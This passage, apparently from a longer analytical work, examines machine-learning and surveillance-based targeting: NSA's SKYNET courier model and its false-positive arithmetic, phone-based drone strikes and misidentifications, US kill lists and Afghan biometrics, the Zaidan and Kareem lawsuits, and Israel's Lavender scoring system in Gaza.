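Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had reported on al-Qaeda and the Taliban for many years, interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and written a book about him. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 somebody left another tape at his office gate. The journalist Peter Bergen, who had known him for more than a decade, called him first class and said that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ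 troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) made a similar point about the pattern of his contacts.

His work would have looked like a courier's in phone records because a reporter who interviews militants has to go where they are, wait for them to get in touch and return to the city with what they have said. A courier does the same but travels for a different purpose and has different conversations, and call records show neither the purpose nor what was said. More data of the same kind would not have helped much. The random forest may have quite accurately measured what it was built to measure, the similarity between his phone use and a courier's.

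The slide gives Zaidan a number in the government's database of suspected terrorists, which suggests that officials had a file on him before the software flagged him. Nobody has published the basis for that entry. If it was his contacts with militants, the file and the score were based on the same facts, although the file would have looked like independent confirmation to an analyst who looked him up. The analysts also knew that he was a journalist, since they put his employer on the slide, but they still presented him as an example of what the program could find. Zaidan later sued the US government, and the next section covers that case along with the kill lists.

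Letters from the house where American forces killed bin Laden in 2011 suggest that al-Qaeda treated Zaidan as a journalist. In one, bin Laden discussed the timing of a documentary Zaidan was planning and told his deputies not to interfere in how it was made. In another, he worried that someone might track journalists by satellite without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera".

### Why most alarms would be false

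A false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent sounds very low, but its meaning depends on how rare couriers are. Suppose there are *N* phones, and a share *p* of them belong to couriers. The system detects a share *s* of the couriers' phones and wrongly flags a share *f* of all the others. It therefore flags *spN* couriers' phones and *f*(1 − *p*)*N* other phones. Dividing the couriers by the total, *N* cancels out:

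share of flagged phones that belong to couriers = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The slides give two of the three numbers. The detection rate *s* is 0.5, because the analysts set the threshold to miss half of the couriers, and *f* is 0.0018 or 0.00008. Nobody knows *p*. If 2,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, which seems high for people carrying messages for a few senior leaders, about one phone in 27,500 would be a courier's.

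The system would then find 1,000 couriers at either rate. At 0.18 per cent it would also flag about 99,000 other phones, so only 1 per cent of its alarms would be right. At 0.008 per cent it would flag about 4,400 others, and 18.5 per cent would be right. The result changes a great deal with the assumed number of couriers:

| Couriers' phones among 55 million | Correct alarms at a 0.18% false-positive rate | Correct alarms at a 0.008% false-positive rate |
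|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 1.0% | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 9.2% | 69.5% |

If there were 2,000 couriers, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about two in a million for nine in ten alarms to be correct, roughly 40 times lower than the best rate on the slides. The same arithmetic applies to any system that scores a whole population, including Israel's Lavender, which a later section covers.

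The analysts concentrated on the 500 highest-scoring phones instead of treating every phone above the threshold as a suspect's. That would raise the share of real couriers among the selected phones, but it would also miss more couriers. If 0.008 per cent of ordinary phones outscored a typical courier's phone, about 4,400 would rank above it among all 55 million, so only couriers with unusually high scores would reach the top 500.

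The consequences for the people on the list depend on what it was for. A list that is four-fifths wrong would be indefensible as grounds for an attack, but rather good for choosing phones for analysts to look into, since it would raise the chance of finding a courier from one in 27,500 to nearly one in five.

### How far to trust the error rates

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published a critique of the program based on the slides. Nextgov, in *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), summarised the critique's main points, including the figure of 99,000 people wrongly labelled. The critique relied on Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball said the model had very few known terrorists to learn from, and that if the NSA had trained and tested it on the same records, the agency's assessment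 was "completely bullshit".

This objection does not apply to the detection rate, because the slides describe holding each of the seven couriers out of the training data before testing on that courier. It may apply to the false-positive rate. The analysts trained on 100,000 random phones and reported results on a test set of 100,000, and the slides don't make clear whether these were different phones. If they were the same, the forest had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent, and it would flag far fewer of them than of phones outside the training set.

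Seven couriers are also too few to support precise claims. Finding three or four of the seven is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. A possible sign of this instability appears in the slides, where adding the extra training examples cut the false-positive rate by a factor of more than 20 but slightly worsened another measure, which rewards placing couriers at the very top of the ranking.

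Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method and that the problems were insufficient, unrepresentative training data and inadequate validation. The training data could hardly have been representative, because the NSA could learn only from couriers it had already caught or noticed. The forest would tend to find others who behaved like them and miss more careful couriers, and those who never carried a phone would not appear in the records.

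The true error rate could have been higher or lower than the slides suggest. Ball's objections are good reasons not to rely on 0.008 per cent, but they don't show that 99,000 is the right number. That figure assumes someone applied the threshold from the weaker version of the program to the entire country.

### Following the phone to the person

Even a perfect list of couriers' phones would have left the matching still to do, because somebody else might be carrying the phone.

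In 2014 the journalists Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in The Intercept on how American forces located phones. Scahill told Democracy Now! that drones carried devices that imitated a phone mast and forced a phone to connect, which let operators locate it to within about 30 feet. The devices could look for either the SIM card or the handset, which have separate identities. The military called its system GILGAMESH, and the CIA called its system SHENANIGANS. Schneier on Security's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* explains that the drone located the phone while circling, and quotes a secret document in which an NSA team describes a new algorithm for doing this.

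Scahill and Greenwald's main source was an unnamed former drone operator who had worked with JSOC. "It's really like we're targeting a cell phone," he told them, and said crews fired hoping the right man was holding it. He also said some Taliban leaders knew about the method. According to Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data*, he described fighters who mixed all their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and each left with a different one. Phones may also change hands innocently, when people lend them to relatives or sell them.

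Scahill said that a strike required two sources of intelligence, but that these could be a phone signal and an aerial image, with no informant to confirm who had the phone. A White House spokeswoman replied that the government did not choose targets on the basis of a single source, which is compatible with Scahill's description. An aerial image can confirm that someone is where the signal comes from, but it seldom shows who he is. Leaked documents support the claim that the location systems existed. The claim that strikes depended on them so heavily rests largely on the operator's account, and someone in one unit may not have seen all the evidence that others used.

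The best-documented case of this kind of error comes from Afghanistan. On 2 September 2010 an American air strike in Takhar province hit a convoy of people campaigning in a parliamentary election. The intended target was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar. In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the research organisation Afghanistan Analysts Network, Clark (2011) concluded that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. Clark interviewed survivors, police and senior officers in the Special Forces unit responsible.

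emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes Clark's reconstruction. Information from a detainee led the unit to Amin, and analysts then mapped his network by monitoring phones. They came to believe that a SIM card in Kabul, which Amin had been calling, had passed into his hands, and that he had begun to call himself Zabet Amanullah. In fact Amanullah was a real and locally prominent man who was using his own phone. According to Amin, the two had spoken by phone two days before the strike.

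From then on, every accurate reading of the phone's position brought the aircraft closer to the wrong man. The analysts never looked into Amanullah's background. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, watching election coverage on television or talking to local people would have exposed the mistake. When Clark pressed the officers about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they answered that they were tracking telephones, not names.

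The NATO-led force in Afghanistan continued to insist that the two men were the same person, and the officers called their technical evidence irrefutable. But the researcher Michael Semple later found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him. *Pretty Unreal* (Foust 2011) recounts that the Afghanistan Analysts Network checked Amin's account of himself against the Special Forces' statements about him and against two independent sources. The military may have had secret evidence that Clark could not see, but it is difficult to imagine any that would show that two men with separate biographies, one of them still alive, were the same person.

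No published evidence connects SKYNET with the Takhar strike, which took place in a different country almost two years before the June 2012 slides. The strike still shows that phone analysis could lead to a missile strike on the wrong man, even without a scoring system.

### Did SKYNET kill anyone?

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats the strongest version of the accusation that followed the 2016 critique. The argument rests on three points: the program scored millions of Pakistanis, its errors could have been numerous, and American drones killed many people in Pakistan. Supporters can also cite General Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, who said, "We kill people based on metadata."

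Hayden's remark is limited evidence about SKYNET. He was not talking about the program, and he left the NSA in 2005 and the CIA in 2009, at least two years before the events in the leaked slides. He did confirm that phone records could lead to killings abroad, but ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) reported that he went on to say the government did not do this with "this metadata", apparently meaning the phone records of Americans.

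The dates also weaken the accusation. Drone strikes in Pakistan began in 2004, but in June 2012 the analysts were still describing experiments and saying that much remained to be done. The number of strikes weakens it too. If the agency had treated every alarm at the 0.18 per cent error rate as a target, it would have had about 100,000 targets, but the United States carried out only hundreds of strikes in Pakistan.

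Killing a newly discovered courier would also have thrown away the chance to follow him to someone more important. The CIA had already found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier, partly through his phone calls. This suggests that killing couriers was not the purpose of the search, though it doesn't rule out strikes on people SKYNET had flagged.

The usual reply to the accusation is that the program only produced leads for people to examine, and the slides support this. One shows a "human in the loop" who reads the travel reports, evaluates them and sets priorities. *The Guardian*'s Martin Robbins questioned whether SKYNET's results were a basis for targeting decisions at all. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, it is unlikely that officials chose targets with the program alone, and much more likely that phone analysis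 was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

SKYNET's output was probably only a lead, but a lead may still contribute to a strike. Once a phone is on a surveillance list, analysts read its owner's calls and journeys as those of a suspect. If the agency then passes the phone's details to a unit that can strike it, a signal and an image may satisfy the two-source rule even though they establish only where the phone is. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees only the travel reports, because a person could misread a journalist's travel just as the random forest did. Calling Al Jazeera would have given the reviewer more information about the journalist.

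Just Security also warns that governments put far more resources into finding targets than into identifying civilians, so the evidence that reaches a commander may be skewed towards guilt. Civilians cannot stay away from danger if they don't know that lending a phone or visiting the next city counts against them.

No public document connects a SKYNET score with a particular strike. Public documents also don't show which of the top 500 the NSA later monitored, whether it passed any of their numbers to the CIA or JSOC, or whether the courier model went beyond the experimental stage. They don't rule out any of these possibilities either. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used the results, and it did not respond when SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* asked whether the program, or some version of it, was still running.

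## Kill lists and biometric watchlists

An analyst who found a suspect through phone records, an informant or a captured document could propose that person for a list of people whom American forces had permission to kill or capture. The press calls several such lists "the kill list". The military's list for the war in Afghanistan, the Joint Prioritized Effects List, held more than 2,000 names, according to military records that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Muhammad Amin, the Taliban official whom American forces meant to kill in Takhar, was on it. JSOC and the CIA kept separate lists for countries such as Yemen and Somalia, with some names on both.

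In October 2012 *The Washington Post* reported that the National Counterterrorism Center had combined these lists in a database that officials called the "disposition matrix". It recorded each suspect's biography, location and associates alongside ways of dealing with him, such as a sealed indictment, an arrest by a friendly government or a drone strike. An unnamed former official said the method depended on where the suspect was. The Saudis would pick him up if he was in Saudi Arabia, and the Americans might seize him at sea if he was travelling to Somalia. In Yemen, the Americans would kill him or have the Yemenis arrest him.

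### From nomination to strike

The fullest public account of how a name moved through the system comes from a secret Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. The Intercept published it in October 2015, along with other documents from an unnamed source. (Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, later pleaded guilty to leaking classified documents to a reporter and received a 45-month prison sentence.)

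A JSOC task force gathered what several agencies knew about a suspect. Staff condensed the file into a "baseball card", a short summary with his photograph and alleged role. The card went up through the regional command and the Joint Chiefs to the defence secretary, then to a committee of cabinet-level officials and the president. This took 58 days on average. Once the president approved, forces had 60 days to carry out the strike.

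Obama's 2013 rules spread the decision more widely. The department that nominated someone prepared a profile, and lawyers and senior officials from other departments reviewed it. The head of the nominating department could approve the killing if all the others agreed. If they did not, or if the target was American, the president decided.

Some of this review was thorough. In 2012 the *New York Times* described regular video conferences in which more than 100 officials went through suspects' biographies. One participant wanted to know what made someone a "facilitator" for al-Qaeda, and whether opening a gate for a terrorist's car would be enough. A name could take five or six sessions to win approval, and officials removed people who no longer seemed to pose an imminent threat. This is some of the better evidence that people, not software, choose the targets. But the officials were debating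 what a file implied, and most of them probably had little besides the file to judge whether its contents were true.

After a target was approved, the people running the operation had to identify him, not decide whether he deserved to be on the list. A drone crew over Yemen, for example, had to decide whether he was the man getting into a car. Obama's requirement of near certainty applied to this identification and to the safety of bystanders. A crew could therefore identify a man correctly and with near certainty even if the file used to condemn him was wrong.

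The 60-day limit offers some protection because it stops an approval from lasting for years. How much it protects depends on whether anyone looks for new evidence when the approval expires, since a second committee reading the same card would probably reach the same conclusion.

### Operation Haymaker

The same leak included slides from 2013 about Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign against al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders in the mountains of north-eastern Afghanistan. The military counted a "jackpot" when it got its intended target. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's air strikes killed more than 200 people, 35 of whom were jackpots. In one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets.

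These figures are not an error rate, though critics often treat them as one. A strike that killed a listed commander and his five bodyguards would count as one success and five unintended deaths, although all six might have been lawful targets in that war. The slides do not give the number of civilians among the unintended deaths. According to The Intercept's source, the military recorded people it killed but had not targeted as "enemies killed in action" unless evidence later showed they were not fighters.

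Haymaker is therefore a poor measure of mistakes, but it does show how few of the dead anyone had vetted by name. Officials defended targeted killing by pointing to the care they took over each person on a list, yet fewer than one in five of those killed in this campaign had been vetted that way. Most of the rest died because they were near someone who had. Identifying people was also easier than in Yemen or Somalia, since the Americans had bases and ground troops in Afghanistan.

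Even a strike with a single victim can miss the person on the list. In May 2023 a Hellfire missile killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a former bricklayer, while he was tending sheep in north-western Syria. Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader. Social media users soon named Masto as the victim. SpaceWar reports that an American general's team then interviewed more than 40 witnesses and visited sites in the United States, Iraq and Jordan, and that Central Command acknowledged it had harmed a civilian. The investigation ended in mid-November, six months after Masto was named online.

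### The evidence needed to put someone on a list

The kill lists are separate from the general terrorist watchlist, which an FBI-led centre maintains for border officers, police and others who screen people. The watchlist does not authorise anyone to kill. Officials can add a person to it on "reasonable suspicion". The government's 2013 guidance, which The Intercept published in 2014, requires more than a hunch but says that "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts are not necessary". This low standard makes sense if the result is a longer airport interview, but it also produces a long list, which held about 680,000 people by the count The Intercept obtained.

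The number of reviewers suggests that officials applied a much higher standard to kill lists. The published rules require the target to pose a continuing, imminent threat, but they do not specify how sure officials must be that he does. In a lawsuit, federal judge Rosemary Collyer found the 2013 rules too imprecise for a court to check whether officials had applied them reasonably, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018).

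The lists can still affect one another. An entry on a low-standard list gives an analyst a reason to look harder at someone, and what the analyst finds may go into a nomination. Each step may be reasonable, but the reviewers at the end need to know that an early item in the file was only a suspicion. They can't tell this if the file simply describes the person as a "known terrorist associate".

### Identifying people by their bodies

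Phones change hands and many people share a name, so neither reliably identifies a person. In Afghanistan the American military tried to solve this problem with biometrics, physical characteristics that stay with a person, such as fingerprints and iris patterns. GAO's *Defense Biometrics* (2012), an audit by the US Congress's investigative arm, reported that American forces had recorded the biometrics of more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011. Annie Jacobsen, a journalist who wrote a book about the program, said in Salon's *How the Afghan war shaped the surveillance state* (2021) that the goal was to include 80 per cent of Afghan civilians.

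Soldiers recorded people at checkpoints, at base gates and on patrol. According to Karimi (2025), in *Tracking and Targeting*, patrols had orders to stop every young man they came across, and each record took at least half an hour. One soldier worked the handheld device, which scanned the man's fingers and irises and photographed his face, while others stood guard.

The device first compared the scans with a watchlist stored in its memory, so the soldiers could learn at once whether they had stopped a wanted man. They later connected the device to a computer network, which copied the new record from server to server until it reached a central database in West Virginia. Software there compared the record with earlier ones and with fingerprints lifted from evidence such as the remains of bombs.

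GAO describes a case in which soldiers recorded a man's biometrics during an operation in March 2009. Two years later, technicians found fingerprints on evidence, and the database linked them to the 2009 record. In November 2011, the man agreed to a new scan while taking a job with the Americans, and the system linked it to the evidence. The match did not depend on him giving the same name each time.

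The software had established only that one man's fingers had touched an object. An analyst had to use the rest of the evidence to classify him as someone who built bombs, sold batteries or had picked something up in a field.

Analysts used such links to decide whom to put on the biometric watchlist for Afghanistan, which held more than 33,000 names. The list had five levels, none of which authorised killing the person listed. Depending on the level, soldiers who met a listed person would detain him, question him, keep him off American bases, bar him from training or employment, or track his movements and contacts.

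The military's case for the system rests largely on arrests. *Biometric Enabled Intelligence in Regional Command East*, an article from the National Defense University's press, credits biometrics with taking away insurgents' anonymity and reports a rise in arrests and warrants. GAO reports that about 3,000 known enemy fighters had been identified by 2011, roughly one for every 370 people recorded. Defense One's *GAO Finds Pentagon Still Struggling with Biometrics* (2017) reports that auditors later found biometrics and forensic evidence had enabled the military to kill or capture 1,700 people since 2008. That total combines deaths and captures, so it links the program to killing without showing how many people were killed.

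### Errors in the records

A fingerprint or iris scan is of little use without an accurate record attached to it. In 2011 Army officials found that about 4,000 sets of biometrics from the early years of the program had become separated from the identities they belonged to, a large number for a watchlist of 33,000. That October, 1,800 were still separated. The officials mainly blamed faults in synchronising data between computers, and GAO could find no office that accepted responsibility for the data while it was being sent to West Virginia. GAO's auditors worried that fighters would go undetected.

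Answers were also slow to come back. Once a record reached the central database, matching it and replying took an average of 22 minutes, but the whole exchange could take from less than a day to more than two weeks. The system was designed for records to arrive within four hours. By the time an answer came, the man had often gone home. Commanders also chose unsuitable people for training, such as drivers, and the Marines once gave biometric duties to musicians with no preparation. This could lead to poor scans, which are harder to match.

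Similar names also led to misidentification. In July 2012 an American lieutenant, Clint Lorance, ordered his platoon to fire on several unidentified Afghan villagers, and two of them died. A court martial convicted him of murder. His lawyers later argued that the two dead men, who were grape farmers, were Taliban fighters. According to Jacobsen's book about the platoon, one lawyer reached this conclusion by linking the men to known bomb-makers with similar but not identical names, an account that a HistoryNet review found convincing. President Trump pardoned Lorance in 2019.

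A correct match can also spread the effects of a wrong listing. If an informant with a grudge gets a man onto the watchlist, every scanner in the country will flag him, and each soldier who sees the alert will have good reason to believe he is the wanted man. Karimi writes that it became common for Afghans to lose visas or jobs because of a wrong entry on a security watchlist. The Pentagon has rules for removing people from the biometric list, and DoD OIG's *Evaluation of DoD Support to Other Agencies’ Requests for Screening* (2023) reviewed whether officials had followed them. The rules seem to be instructions to staff, though, and an Afghan farmer would probably not have known they existed.

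The Taliban used the same kind of technology to identify people to kill. Karimi recounts that in 2017 they stopped a bus, scanned the passengers, identified ten members of the Afghan security forces and executed them on the spot.

### The farmer in the purple hat

Biometrics are hard to use in air strikes because the scanner has to be close to the person. Jacobsen told Salon that the Pentagon's research agency hoped to read irises from 500 feet, but drones usually fly much higher than that. Even if a man's fingerprints are on file, the drone crew still has to recognise him by his phone, his vehicle, his clothes or the places he visits.

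Jacobsen also described cameras on a tethered balloon that filmed the countryside around a platoon's outpost and recorded the location of what they filmed. The Army fed such footage into Palantir software, which combined it with other data to help find people to attack.

Annie Jacobsen's *First Platoon* (2021) describes how the military, using this kind of tracking, mistook a farmer in a purple hat for a bomb-maker until someone who knew better objected. This is one journalist's account, so it can't show how often such mistakes happened or how often no one objected.

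A hat makes one man in a field easy to follow, but it is a poor way to identify him. Once he has been labelled a bomb-maker, his ordinary movements are easy to read as a bomb-maker's, much as the Uruzgan crew took prayers for a sign of the Taliban. An objection from someone with separate knowledge of the people involved is worth more than another officer's view of the same screen because, as Wolf argues, it brings in information that the first identification did not use.

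### Two journalists go to court

A person on a kill list is usually best placed to know whether the listing is a mistake. In March 2017 two journalists sued the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies, arguing that the government had put them on the kill list without giving them a chance to contest it. One was Ahmad Zaidan, whom NSA analysts had picked out as a likely courier. The other was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who reported from rebel-held Syria and often interviewed fighters there.

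Zaidan's evidence was a leaked document that placed him in an intelligence database. Kareem cited five narrow escapes in the summer of 2016. Two strikes hit his news organisation's office in Idlib city, and another hit a place near Aleppo where he had just finished an interview. A fourth destroyed his team's vehicle and overturned the pickup he was sitting in. In August an explosion went off a few yards from his car.

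Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims in June 2018, when she ruled on the government's first attempt to end the case. As the Congressional Research Service explains, she let him rely on the leaked document but did not accept that everyone in an intelligence database was also on the kill list. Her rejection of that inference seems logically right, given how many people such databases hold. Without the inference he had no case, and he did not appeal.

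The judge found Kareem's account plausible enough to let part of his case continue. She would not review whether the listing was arbitrary, but held that an American citizen could claim a constitutional right to be heard before his government decided to kill him. She compared him to Americans the government had detained as enemy fighters, who already had the right to contest the evidence against them.

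The two sides then spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to read a written submission from Kareem and take it into account if it had decided to target him or was thinking of doing so. Kareem declined and asked to see the government's information so that he could rebut it. A submission might have cleared up a simple case of mistaken identity, but if the government had misinterpreted a particular meeting or phone call, Kareem would have had to guess which one.

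In January 2019, in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold information from a court when disclosure could endanger national security. Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia conceded that there may be no constitutional right more essential than due process before the government takes a life, but she dismissed the case that September.

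### The government's case for secrecy

The acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, and the director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, had given the court their reasons for withholding information in public and secret statements. If the government told a man that it was trying to kill him, he could change his habits and escape. If it confirmed that it had information about him, he might work out the source and cut it off. Disclosing details of air strikes could also hinder American operations in Syria.

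These are serious reasons, and they apply even to people who are not on any list. If the government told those people that they had nothing to fear, anyone who got no answer would be warned, so it has to refuse to answer everybody to protect the secret.

Kareem proposed a compromise similar to the rules for secret evidence in American criminal trials, which let judges approve summaries or substitutes for classified documents. Only the court and lawyers with security clearance would have access. Collyer answered that those rules exist because a government that prosecutes someone must either share vital evidence or drop the charges. Kareem was the one suing, so the government had no charges to drop. By this reasoning, he would have had more opportunity to contest the evidence as a defendant in a terrorism trial than he had as a possible target for a missile.

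Judge Collyer read the secret statements to decide whether the information had to stay secret, and did not have to decide whether it was accurate or about the right person. This is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the arguments for keeping a file from Kareem don't justify preventing a judge from checking it.

### The appeal

The appeal court avoided the question of secrecy. Henderson (2021), in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, writing for a panel of three judges, replaced Collyer's ruling with a dismissal for lack of standing. Kareem had no right to bring the case because he had not plausibly shown that the United States had tried to kill him.

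Many forces were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo that summer, and Syrian and Russian aircraft soon began an intense bombardment of eastern Aleppo. Kareem had first stated that a Hellfire, an American type of missile, hit his team's vehicle, but his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain. Kareem was sitting in another vehicle at the time, and other people were nearby in each incident. Henderson thought the Syrian government or its allies were likelier culprits, because Kareem worked for an outlet that publicised the rebels' views. She reasoned that if his evidence were enough, anyone with a phone and some militant contacts who had been near several explosions in a war zone could sue.

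This reading of the evidence is hard to fault, since near misses in Aleppo in 2016 were a poor guide to what was on a list in Washington. But it leaves a wrongly listed person with very little to use. Zaidan had a document but no missile attacks to cite, and Kareem could cite only the attacks. The government holds the records that would settle the matter, and Kareem could not ask for them until he had made his claim plausible without them.

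The government had gone further in its arguments. According to the ABA Journal's *US can kill its own citizens without review*, its lawyer contended that no court could review such a killing when state secrets were involved. The judges did not rule on that claim. The Supreme Court then declined to hear Kareem's case and gave no reason, according to Reprieve, a human rights organisation whose lawyers had worked on it.

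People kept off an aeroplane by the general watchlist can file a complaint with the Department of Homeland Security, and since 2015 the government has told Americans who do so whether they are on the No Fly List. The 2013 rules for lethal strikes provide no remedy. Anwar al-Awlaki's father sued to stop the government from killing his son, but a court held that he lacked standing. After the killing he sued for compensation, which a court also refused.

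People who suspect they have been wrongly listed can write to the government, as it invited Kareem to do, but they will not learn whether anyone has read the letter. Otherwise, the error has to be corrected from inside the government, by an official who doubts the file or an observer who recognises that the man on the screen is someone else.

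## Lavender: scoring the people of Gaza

In Gaza in late 2023, Israeli officers reportedly drew on a list of up to 37,000 names produced by a program called Lavender. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name he checked, whereas American officials could spend weeks deciding whether to put one man on a kill list.

That account comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had taken part in using AI to choose people to kill. They served in the war that followed the attack of 7 October 2023, led by the Palestinian armed group Hamas, which killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of what they said.

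### What the officers described

The officers said that in earlier wars Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Before each killing, intelligence staff cross-checked the evidence of the man's rank, found his address and phone number, and worked out when he was home. They could do this for a few dozen men. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing, however junior, was a target of this kind. It had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

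People made that decision, and Wolf finds no sign that software played any substantial part in it. Lavender supplied the names. Its developers trained it on information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so that it learned which features they shared. It then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

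People familiar with the system told the Washington Post, for an investigation published in December 2024, that a score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. These are indirect signs of militancy, and some of them become much less useful in a war. According to a Human Rights Watch release, *Gaza*, on 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in parts of northern Gaza to leave. After that, a new address might show only that someone had obeyed. *Algorithmic targeting* (Ismailovic, 2025), a paper for the Belgian research group GRIP, cites two French researchers who point out that journalists, human rights activists and people fleeing bombs also change their numbers often. It isn't publicly known how much weight Lavender gave to these signs, or whether anyone adjusted the weights after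 the evacuation order.

A score made someone a target only if it passed a threshold, which officers adjusted. B., a senior officer, said his superiors constantly demanded more targets, so on days when too few people scored highly enough, the army attacked people with lower scores. The list reached 37,000 names at its peak. B. said its length kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and broader definitions included police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data also included civil defence workers. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

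At first officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence on a junior suspect or ask why the system had marked him. They only had to confirm that he was a man, because they believed the military wings had no women. B., who checked dozens of people a day by listening to their voices, said he added no value as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Each strike still required an assessment of the likely harm to bystanders.

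The names then went into tracking programs. One, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a listed man entered his family's home, and the officer marked the house for bombing. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision.

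The six accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others dated the approval of Lavender to about two weeks into the war, and one said the tracking expanded to everyone on the list some weeks later. The six may have served in different places. Noah Sylvia notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, that Israeli targeting procedures probably differed between sectors and commanders. The figure of 37,000 is not a death toll, and nobody has published the number of listed people whom the army attacked.

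### The military's answer

In April 2024 the IDF told *The Guardian*, which had also reported the officers' claims, that it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF (2024) set out its procedure in a longer statement, issued that June and last updated on 19 October 2026. An analyst must examine the intelligence and identify the target, an intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander decides whether to strike. The rules do not let anyone identify a target from Lavender alone.

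The IDF and the officers agree on more than they seem to. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, points out that both describe software that compiles information on suspected militants and a person who approves each target. The IDF does not explicitly deny that some reviews took 20 seconds. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the military is describing how the process is supposed to work, while the officers are describing what people did in the first weeks. This is plausible, and if so, the IDF's rules, however strict, are weak evidence of how officers used Lavender in October 2023.

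Accounts of Lavender conflict over whether it makes predictions. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a commander in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a system that learned from lists of known militants, looked for people like them and ranked the results. His staff set the threshold. He said the system had found Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021 and stressed that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scored people by how likely they were to be militants. The IDF may be distinguishing between ranking suspects and identifying terrorists, but ranking people this way is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word.

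A better defence is that further review followed the 20-second check. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, call the reported check alarming if the report is accurate, but place it very early in the process. They say the proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine it and sometimes reject it. Mimran is a former IDF legal adviser. If the target room looked again at whether each man was a militant, the first check would matter much less. But B. said that once he had confirmed the target was a man, the only remaining step was to examine the harm to bystanders. Later reviewers may also have struggled to tell which cases needed more scrutiny. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

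Elliott doubts that the lawyers could have kept up. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. That would allow nearly 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target, which is hurried but 50 times as long as 20 seconds. The estimate is also a poor guide to Lavender, because those strikes came before the army reportedly approved the system for sweeping use, and intelligence staff may have studied many of the targets for years. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under Elliott's essay that lawyers cannot always read every file in a large war, and that claims from unnamed sources should be treated with much more caution.

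More than a dozen Washington Post sources gave a more mixed account than either side. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet proposals from Lavender and from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other physical targets. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that at certain times the target only had to be male.

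*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites this investigation in saying that the first reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. The Washington Post's reporting supports the second point better than the first. It shows that many reviews took far longer than 20 seconds, but that some were as cursory as B. said. It is unknown how often each kind of review came before a strike. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where soldiers used the tools, or how far they combined them with other intelligence.

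### What "90 per cent accurate" means

A 10 per cent error rate could mean that a tenth of the people Lavender marked were not militants, or that Lavender was wrong about a tenth of everyone it assessed.

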